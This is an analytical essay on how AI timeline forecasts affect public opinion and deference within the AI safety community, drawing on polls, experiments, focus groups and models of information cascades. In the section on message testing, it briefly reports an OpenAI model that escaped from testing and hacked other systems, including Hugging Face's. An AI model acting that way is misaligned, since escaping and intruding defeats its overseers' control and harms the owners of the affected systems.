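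The best evidence on videos is *Memes > Doom* (2026), a study by the political scientist Andy Hall and colleagues. They searched YouTube and TikTok for keywords associated with positive or negative views of AI and collected about 25,000 videos from 2026, with more than 2 billion total views. Language models classified each transcript as embracing or resisting AI and assigned it a topic, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by about three to one.

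| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

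The shares are weighted by views. Existential risk makes up 8% of the resisting side, which is about a quarter of the total, so if the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, it accounts for only about 2% of what people watched. Timeline forecasts have no category of their own but appear within others, as in a popular YouTube video of Geoffrey Hinton titled "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!" The study found that many of the most popular videos about existential risk feature well-known figures like Hinton or summarize their views, so much of this material starts with experts rather than ordinary users. The sample also leaves out the 80,000 Hours film about *AI 2027*, which came out in 2025.

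The three-to-one ratio is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks. One commenter on the study objected that it classified the attitudes of creators, not audiences, so a video would count as embracing AI even if its comments were full of complaints about "AI slop". Another questioned whether a funny AI-generated video expresses any opinion about AI. Someone who posts an AI-generated video of dancing pandas may still dread what AI will do to their job. If the shares apply to the videos counted in the ratio, removing memes and effects lowers it from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The ratio also depends on which keywords were used to find the videos.

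The videos also don't show what audiences would have chosen to watch without sponsorship. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that videos backed by AI safety groups don't always discuss the worst outcomes, and that some explain how researchers measure the speed of AI progress. Explanatory videos like these are the most likely to introduce someone to a timeline, and a sponsor may have paid for them.

Even so, the study is useful evidence that people who aren't looking for forecasts mostly see jokes, job-hunting tips and arguments about art. Data centers are the subject of only 6% of resisting content, although 65% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll opposed building one in their community, so a subject can matter a great deal to people without appearing often in their feeds.

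The most organized opponents in these videos are artists and their supporters, who aren't arguing about timelines either. They gather on TikTok under hashtags such as #noAI and #stopAIart, encourage one another to commission human artists, and coordinate requests to remove AI-generated work. They believe AI has already done harm by taking artists' drawings, so a forecast that it will surpass humans in 2027 or 2035 makes little difference to them.

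### Do people change their plans?

Some people are frightened by what they read, as Nahman and Pearl's readers were. On TikTok, Hall and colleagues found young people saying "our generation is cooked" and creators announcing that AI was replacing them. These accounts show that people react this way, but not how often, how long the reactions last, or whether they lead anyone to change degree, leave a job or stop saving for retirement.

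Polls come closer to measuring this for jobs. In YouGov's spring poll, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs. Of those with jobs, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI. Only 2% of respondents said this had already happened to them, and 74% said it had happened to nobody they knew. Most of the worry must therefore come from something other than direct experience of such losses or cuts. Forecasts could be the source, but so could news of layoffs, office gossip or trying a chatbot.

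Polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI and jobs. In March, Quinnipiac found that Gen Z, the youngest adults it interviewed, was the most pessimistic generation. In May, CBS News and YouGov polled 2,064 adults and found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. CBS suggested that this was because young people use AI more and feel they understand it better. That can't easily explain Quinnipiac's result, since Gen Z presumably used AI just as much in March. Differences in the questions or age groups are a likelier reason for the conflicting results.

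Even if we could measure worry precisely, we would not know what people do about it. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research on public attitudes, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stressed that thoughts, feelings and actions differ. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions, the vast majority of those put to the public concerned what people think. Anthis and colleagues give the example of online privacy, which people say they value highly but do little to protect. Fors Connolly and colleagues plausibly suggest that expectations about AI could influence how people invest and what they study, but their survey measured neither.

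The effect of Shumer's advice to start using AI, for example, is hard to detect. About seven weeks after he published it, 18% of Americans told YouGov they used AI tools at least daily and 26% said they never did. The 18% would include people who took his advice, but also people who already used AI and people whose employers had just bought it. To find out whether his essay changed how much people used AI, a researcher would need to know how much its readers used it beforehand and how much similar people who never saw the essay used it afterwards.

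The same applies to savings and careers. Someone who leaves a law degree after reading *AI 2027* may blame the forecast for a decision that was already close, while someone who reads it and carries on as before has nothing to report. Pearl heard from frightened readers because those who weren't worried had no reason to write in.

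## Does hearing a short timeline change people's minds?

Experimenters can choose at random who reads a forecast, which lets them separate its effect from changes that would have happened anyway. With enough people, readers and non-readers start out almost alike, so a later difference between the two groups probably comes from the forecast.

The main experiment on whether AI timelines change people's minds took place in March 2024, when the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten many kinds of jobs, including those of software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text gave the date as 2026 for one group, 2030 for the second and 2060 for the third. The control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's,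 rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

### The date made little difference

Menon and Zhang published the results in The Journal of Politics. According to the abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of any of those policies. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different.

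*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a public summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, seems to contradict itself. It reports that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry. The abstract is clear that a nearer date did not cause more worry than a distant one. The summary's two statements can both be true if each compares people who read a forecast with people who read none.

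As an invented example, suppose the four groups had 610 people each. Researchers often measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. With groups of this size, the gap between one group and the control would have to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Pooling the three other groups lowers that threshold to about 0.09, because an average over 1,830 people is less noisy. Now suppose the 2026 and 2030 versions each raised worry by 0.09 and the 2060 version raised it by 0.12. Only the 2060 version would be significant on its own. The pooled effect of 0.10 would also be significant, but the gap of 0.03 between the 2060 version and the others would be far too small to be.

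Neither the abstract nor the university's summary gives the size of the effects, though the summary describes the rise in worry as "modest". An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of worry to about the 54th. If changing the date from 2060 to 2026 had raised worry by even 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with groups of 610 would very probably have detected it.

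Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect, but that does not show that it worked better than the other two dates, so there may be no difference to explain. Menon and Zhang suggested that it may have worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, since 2026 was less than two years away in March 2024, but the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, a limit that UC Merced acknowledges.

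The effects on expected automation dates are similarly small. People who read about AI's rapid progress predicted that automation might come "somewhat sooner", but the forecasts did not meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would happen. This weakens any conclusion about how short timelines affect those who believe them. A nurse who reads "2026" and still expects to work until retirement has not accepted the forecast, so her lack of alarm does not show how she would feel if she believed it.

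### Why a nearer date was supposed to matter

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account in which people picture distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. Someone moving house in a year may think of it as a fresh start, but the day before, the same person thinks about boxes and where to park the van. An event can also seem distant because it would happen in another place or to other people, or because it seems unlikely.

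Applied to AI, the theory suggests that people think of job losses in 2060 as "technological change" and of job losses in 2026 as missing a mortgage payment. Many campaigners assume that people would demand government action if they felt the threat was close. Menon and Zhang's results count against that assumption, at least when only the date in a short text changes.

They count less clearly against the theory itself. Abstract considerations should carry more weight when people judge distant events, so a person who favors a basic income on principle might support it just as strongly for 2060 as for 2026. Different kinds of distance can also offset each other. Moving a forecast from 2060 to 2026 brings the event closer in time, but if readers find 2026 absurd, they will think the event less likely, which makes it feel more distant. This fits the suggestion about credibility. It also means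 the theory can accommodate almost any result unless researchers measure how close the event feels.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *The As-If Machine*. They built a program that asked people about their lives and then helped them write a story about living through a future event. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the other, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's daily routine. For comparison, some people read an expert's story on the same issue, and others used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

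| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but policy support rose several times as much for satellites as for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarizing. They had also replaced two policy questions with seven sliders between experiments, because answers to the first set had changed so little, so some of the difference may come from better measurement.

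Neither experiment was about AI timelines, but together they suggest that people can feel close to a risk after spending six minutes imagining it in their own lives. Reading a year in a paragraph about other people's predictions does much less to make an event feel close. Even when an event does feel close, support for action may hardly change.

### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

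Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people. All participants in two of the experiments were American, and half of those in the third were British.

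Participants read five headlines with a short introduction to each, except for a control group that read none. Depending on the group, all five were about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

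People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First result | Repeated in the third experiment |
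|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. If all of them were false, about three would have passed the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so the researchers applied a stricter standard. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed that standard. Of the other changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 met it, and the rest missed by a wide margin.

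This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation, but it answers only part of the critics' complaint. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, while a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave something else off, and a legislature has limited time for hearings. An experiment on individual readers cannot measure this competition for space and time.

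People thought catastrophes were less likely than immediate harms, as they usually do in polls, but rated the impact of the two about the same. This makes the ratings hard to take literally, since it seems unlikely that people compared a disaster for all humanity with more misinformation and found them equally serious. They may have been expressing a general unease about AI.

### Which warnings do people find compelling?

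*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings with one another. In October 2025, Trippenbach and Scala, marketing specialists at the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each screen had four messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Each person did this 15 times, seeing a typical message three or four times.

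Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues gave three psychological reasons for its low score: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things they cannot connect with their own experience. They thought that because people underestimate exponential growth, *AI 2027* felt unrealistic to the public and was therefore easy to dismiss.

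The test did not measure any of those causes, and the ranking cannot show whether a message changes minds, because one of the six themes would have come last even if all of them had persuaded people. The test also had no control group and did not measure people's views before and after. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly received message can lower a whole theme's score. Mental health, for example, scored low largely because of the sentence "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

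The researchers' focus groups may help explain why worry about jobs did not lead to support for policies in Menon and Zhang's experiment. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way could believe that AI will take their job in 2026 and sign up for a course without wanting the government to do anything.

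*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026), a report on a newer set of focus groups, suggests that the evidence in a message can matter more than its theme. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious read messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited the worries of AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about future catastrophes. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

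Between the two rounds, more details came out about the OpenAI model that had escaped from testing and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious removed the three executives from the August script and told this story instead. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

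The firm gives no figures for the size of this change. It also altered the script in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole change. Still, the result is relevant to short timelines, because people usually have to trust an expert to believe a forecast about something they have never seen, and they need much less trust to believe in an incident that has already happened.

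Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophes. If people already want a policy for other reasons, frightening them cannot add much support. This could be another reason why researchers find changes in worry without changes in policy views.

### Three minutes and an hour

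A pilot study seems to show that changing people's minds is easy. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said the reading had made them more concerned. Wilson took this as confirmation that public opinion is very open to influence, and argued for building a mass movement.

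The figure doesn't support a claim that strong. Wilson asked people after the reading whether it had affected their concern, but did not ask how concerned they were beforehand. The survey offered five answers: "less concerned", "no change", and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five are increases, so someone who answered at random would have a 60% chance of being counted as more concerned. The question also makes it obvious what the survey is about, and 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have wanted to be encouraging.

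Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 79% came from the warnings. People might report more concern just because the question prompts them to think about extinction. If 40% of a similar group did so after reading a neutral article about how chatbots work, the warnings would account for 39 of the 79 percentage points.

The four texts' scores did not differ significantly. A story in which humans gradually lose control scored highest, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, while the others scored between 1.24 and 1.52. Each text had only about 25 readers, so a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

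People report much less change when researchers ask the same question before and after. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who took a survey before and after the event.

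After roughly an hour, 29 of the 89 gave a higher probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. So about a third became more pessimistic, compared with the four-fifths who said they had after Wilson's three minutes. The comparison is rough because people at the Harvard event chose among seven ranges of probability, and a small change might not have moved them into a new one. They also started out much more worried than most people.

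The audience's median answer rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean gives a better idea of how far the audience moved. People answered in ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median, the middle of the 89 answers, could change only in steps of 20 points.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Those who had heard "a great deal" changed theirs by an average of 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less pessimistic and none became more so.

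Kestin and Soares had no control group either, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because they found Soares unconvincing, the measured effect of the event is too large. Because the survey was anonymous, people had less reason to please the speaker, though they might still have felt some pressure to agree.

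### Are experts harder to move?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something similar with people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 researchers and engineers, and 111 took part. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% accepted. Each then read one of four randomly chosen passages and rated the statements again.

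One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that argues AGI is plausible by 2027. Two others were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline. The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

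Field suggested that experts may be defensive and hold worldviews that are difficult to change. This could be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. An effect would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations for a simple comparison of two groups of 22 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than any of the effects on policy support that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. Asking the same people twice makes a study more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations.

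The experts' comments better explain why a short timeline might not convince them. Asked what was implausible in the reading, one complained that it extrapolated "naively from a graph". Another compared its "OOM-level improvements" (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) with Kurzweil's old arguments about computers and the brain. Both objected to the method behind the forecast, so a more vivid passage or a nearer date would not have convinced them.

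### What have newer experiments added?

An experiment from early 2026 gives firmer evidence that reading about AI risk can change some beliefs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how readers see it, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. They kept the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test.

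Afterward, those people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. For safety testing the ratio was about 37, but part of that change may come from the questions, which were different before and after and always came in the same order.

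The packet did not change beliefs about whether AI would replace people. Six questions asked about this, including whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The combined answers were seven times more probable if the packet had no effect than if it had one. Readers can evidently become gloomier about AI without expecting it to become more capable. The evidence on whether the packet changed beliefs about humans losing control of AI was inconclusive, even though the packet was about catastrophe.

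Many people encounter forecasts in videos, which may not be more persuasive than written vignettes. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text, and a long text with pictures. The video did not perform as well as the researchers expected. The study was not about AI, and an AI-generated clip made for an experiment is very different from a film like the one 80,000 Hours made about *AI 2027*, which viewers chose to watch.

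In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a plan to show educational videos to 1,500 people. Some would learn how machines can replace workers, others would learn how machines can make workers more productive, and a control group would watch a video on an unrelated economics topic. The study would also record whether people take up an offer connected with learning new skills, which is closer to behavior than another question about worry. But it does not vary when AI is said to arrive, and the registry lists no results.

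None of these experiments showed people a forecast repeatedly. Hou and colleagues suggest that small effects may build up over time. Outside a laboratory, people do hear the same claim from a podcast, then a colleague, then a politician, which a single paragraph from unnamed experts doesn't reproduce. In the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, this repetition makes a claim believable. To test whether effects build up, researchers could send a forecast every week for several months to a random half of a large panel, send the other half something else, and see whether the gap between the two groups grows.

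### Would the 2024 results hold today?

Menon and Zhang's participants read about 2026 when it was still in the future and most had much less experience of AI. A researcher repeating the experiment in late 2026 would have to use a date like 2028, which people might find easier to believe. Nearly half of Americans in the autumn 2025 poll already expected expert-level AI within two years. If disbelief in the date limited the 2026 group's worry, the same experiment could now produce more.

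There is also reason to expect each new warning about AI to have less effect as people become familiar with such warnings. Newcomers changed their views most at the Harvard event, and people who knew little about science funding or satellites responded most to Ashkinaze and colleagues' stories. But familiarity with chatbots may not have the same effect, since people can use them every day without having heard an argument about superintelligence.

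The finding about policy looks the more likely to last. As Menon and Zhang note, older research on other risks has also found that making people feel closer to a danger does not necessarily increase their support for preventing it. Changing "2060" to "2028" in a 2026 campaign leaflet would probably not be enough to win votes for a basic income. But the finding is weak evidence of how people respond to an escaped AI model or to a researcher's resignation like Coxon's, because they learn much more than a date from such events.

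The control group in a new experiment would also have already heard forecasts, which was less of a problem in 2024. Suppose two years of headlines about forecasts have raised the country's average worry from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. If a researcher now shows half of a sample one more forecast, both halves may score 6. The researcher would then find no effect, even though forecasts had caused the entire rise.

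## Whom does the AI safety community believe about timelines?

In most of those experiments, strangers read one short text, but people in the AI safety community hear forecasts from colleagues, friends and writers they have followed for years. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists about their beliefs, reports that many of the field's views never reach print. People share some of them only over lunch with colleagues.

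Someone who hears a forecast over lunch may examine the argument and find it convincing, or they may defer, adopting the forecast because they trust the person who made it. Even a professional can find it hard to tell which of these they have done. According to the AI Futures Project's published history of its forecasts, Lifland's view in 2021 roughly matched that of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, who gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060. At the time, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who already had short timelines.

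By January 2024 his median for AGI was 2038. He attributed the change to faster progress than he had expected and perhaps to thinking more about a revised forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He then moved to 2035, which he credited partly to people with shorter timelines. They may have given him good arguments, or their confidence may have swayed him. His recollection is too vague to show how much each contributed.

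### The 2022 survey

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written a long report, known as "bio anchors", that used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order but not the overall pattern.

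The organisers also grouped sources that relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors report in an Open Philanthropy cluster. They grouped Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and put Kokotajlo in a group of his own. The five leading names therefore represented about three separate sources.

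Anyone could take the survey, and the organisers warned that the 91 respondents probably didn't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. The ranking also doesn't show how much weight respondents gave each person. Someone who relies almost entirely on Cotra and someone who combines ten people's opinions might both have put her first.

The number of people who named themselves is probably too high. The survey included no guidance on how much work makes a view one's own, and one of the organisers suspected that people like to claim an independent view because it is "cool" to have one. One respondent later wondered whether their supposedly independent view had been mostly confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

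The survey closed before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before *AI 2027*, so it can't show whom the community believes now. There is little newer evidence. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026, asks what chance its author has of forming a better view than Kokotajlo or Cotra, which suggests that both still had strong reputations. In an argument about whether to trust superforecasters on AI, one of their defenders accepted that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a few others had been more accurate. Kokotajlo recommended a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research after the two talked in August 2025. These three people's remarks can't show how the 2022 ranking has changed.

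### How two opinions can settle the matter

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model to explain how deference can lead a group to the wrong conclusion even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. The model might apply to timelines as follows.

Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive before 2035, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three, and the clues are independent. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

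Ann's clue points to yes, so she says yes. Bob's clue also points to yes, so he agrees. Carol can work out both their clues. If hers points to no, it cancels one of theirs and leaves one clue in favor of yes, so she should be 67% confident in yes and say yes. She would also have said yes if her clue had agreed with theirs, so Dan, who goes next, can't learn anything about her clue from her answer. He is therefore in the same position as Carol, and he and everyone after him also say yes, in what is called an information cascade.

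| First two clues | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Everyone gives the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Everyone gives the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The clues cancel, and the next two people start afresh |

Right cascades are four times as likely as wrong ones, so one cascade in five is wrong. More generally, if each clue is right with probability p, a cascade is right with probability p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

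The hundredth yes adds no information beyond what Ann and Bob revealed, so the group is still only 80% likely to be right. If 101 people had written down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The group's answer also depends on the order of the clues. Everyone says yes if the first four are yes, yes, no, no, but everyone says no if they are no, no, yes, yes.

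A better-informed first speaker can make a group less accurate. Suppose Ann's clue is right 70% of the time and everyone else's is still right 67% of the time. Bob should now agree with her even if his clue points the other way, so nobody after Ann reveals their own clue. The group is right 70% of the time, down from 80% when Ann's clue was no better than the others'. A community with one widely trusted forecaster runs a similar risk if people hear that forecaster's view before stating their own.

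### Is a forum like that?

The people in this model reveal only a yes or a no, while people on a forum can publish their reasons. *CSC200*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, explains the same cascade with colored balls drawn from an urn and compares hearing the reasons behind a vote to seeing every ball. If everyone on LessWrong published all their evidence, a cascade like Ann and Bob's couldn't start.

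But Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people often leave out some of their reasons, especially those they got from someone else, and that wrong cascades can then still form and last forever. A commenter on the October 2022 post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* had spent a year asking people online where their timelines came from. Most didn't answer, and some said only that they had heard a lot of people saying it.

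Exact probabilities also help. If Carol gives a number, she says 67% when her clue disagrees with Ann's and Bob's and 89% when it agrees, so Dan can tell which clue she had. Forecasters who publish full distributions reveal this kind of detail, but it is lost when people round their views to "soon" or "around 2030". Many decisions that depend on a timeline are still yes or no, such as whether a student leaves a degree or a funder pays for a project. Someone who asked more than five funders about research on enhancing human intelligence reported that all of them said the research didn't matter because timelines were short. An observer who saw only their grants couldn't tell whether each funder had reached that view independently.

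Forecasters can also speak more than once, and new evidence about AI keeps arriving. In the model, a cascade is easy to break, however many people have joined it. Suppose a hundred people have said yes when a public test result, about as reliable as one private clue, points to no. If the next person's clue also points to no, that person has two clues on each side and says no. A real consensus that rested on so little evidence would be similarly sensitive to small pieces of news.

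Stubborn people also help. If the first ten speakers are so overconfident that they ignore one another, everyone after them can learn from ten separate clues.

Forecasters who publish models and argue about them are therefore unlikely to repeat Ann and Bob's cascade exactly. It is more plausible among people a step or two removed from them, who know that many impressive people expect AGI soon but don't know their reasons, and who have to choose a job. An availability cascade requires people to find a claim more believable just because it's familiar, but this kind of cascade doesn't.

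### One argument from three friends

A more common mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, or odds of 1 to 4. A friend tells her about an argument strong enough to double those odds. They become 2 to 4, or 33%. Two more friends then tell her that they also expect AGI by 2030, without mentioning that they got the idea from the same argument.

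| How often she counts the argument | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Once | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| Twice | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| Three times | 8 to 4 | 67% |

She should stop at 33%, but if she treats her friends as independent, she ends up at 67%. She then goes from doubting that AGI will come by 2030 to expecting it, even though two-thirds of the doublings counted the same evidence again.

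Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many experimental participants failed to allow for the overlap between their sources, so retold stories affected their beliefs too much. The participants weren't AI forecasters, who may know about this problem and try to correct for it. But doing so requires knowing where each person got the argument.

Ignoring the second and third friends isn't always right either. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of Jane and James, who both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased towards heads. Each flips it five times. Jane gets five heads and raises her estimate to 65%, while James gets four and raises his to 39%. Jane's flips favor a biased coin by a factor of 7.5 and James's by a factor of 2.5, so together they raise the probability to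 83%. This is higher than either person's estimate, and much higher than the 52% that comes from averaging them.

That works only because they flipped the coin separately. If Jane and James had both watched the same five heads, each would say 65%, and 65% would be the right answer. A listener who thought they had seen different flips would arrive at 94%. They state the same probabilities in both cases, so the listener has to ask what they saw.

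Friends who have checked an argument fall somewhere in between. If two of them spent a week looking for a flaw and didn't find one, their agreement is some evidence for the conclusion, though weaker evidence than two new arguments would be.

A commenter on the October 2022 post gave a real example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told the commenter that AI was about to reach some milestone, citing smart people they trusted. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The milestone came about a year later, so the people who believed the claim were right to listen. But they were mostly repeating Hassabis, and they would have agreed with each other just as much if he had been wrong.

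The post suggested that all the community's knowledge about timelines may have come from about ten people. It gave no evidence for that number, though the 2022 survey's short list of leading names is consistent with the community relying on a small group.

Forecasters can also share a source without deferring to each other. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases part of his argument on METR's graph of time horizons, which the AI Futures Project's models also rely on. Someone who follows both gets two interpretations of the graph, but if METR's measurements are misleading, both forecasts are less reliable.

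### What gets a forecaster heard?

A good track record is the most defensible reason to trust a forecaster, but people disagree about what should count as one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an EA Forum post, argues that Yudkowsky had made several dramatic and overconfident predictions, including one in his youth that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone. The writer admitted cherry-picking the examples. The post was partly a response to Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which treated humanity's death from AI as almost certain. That essay contained few new arguments but still caused a big reaction, which the writer took as a sign of how much people deferred to Yudkowsky.

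One commenter accepted that Yudkowsky was often overconfident but said that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed track record. The commenter thought people should defer to original thinkers mainly about which arguments deserve attention, and less about exact probabilities. The original poster replied that the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. Both points seem right, and they apply to timelines too, because someone can be the first to see why AI might arrive soon and still be bad at predicting the year.

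According to the same reply, comparing forecasters' records can mislead. A forecaster who quietly adjusts towards everyone else's opinion will make fewer embarrassing mistakes than one who reports only their own reasoning. People who then defer to the forecaster with the cleaner record are "deferring to people who are deferring to people".

Hassabis was worth listening to for a different reason, which was that he could see unreleased work. That access makes an insider's forecasts valuable for the next year or so, but they are less helpful for 2035, because progress by then depends on research nobody has done yet.

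People can copy and adjust a numerical model. One of the sample statements in the October 2022 post comes from an imaginary person who thinks for half an hour, puts their own numbers into Cotra's framework, and gets a median of 2030. That person has done some independent work but still relies on Cotra for the structure of the model, as they acknowledge.

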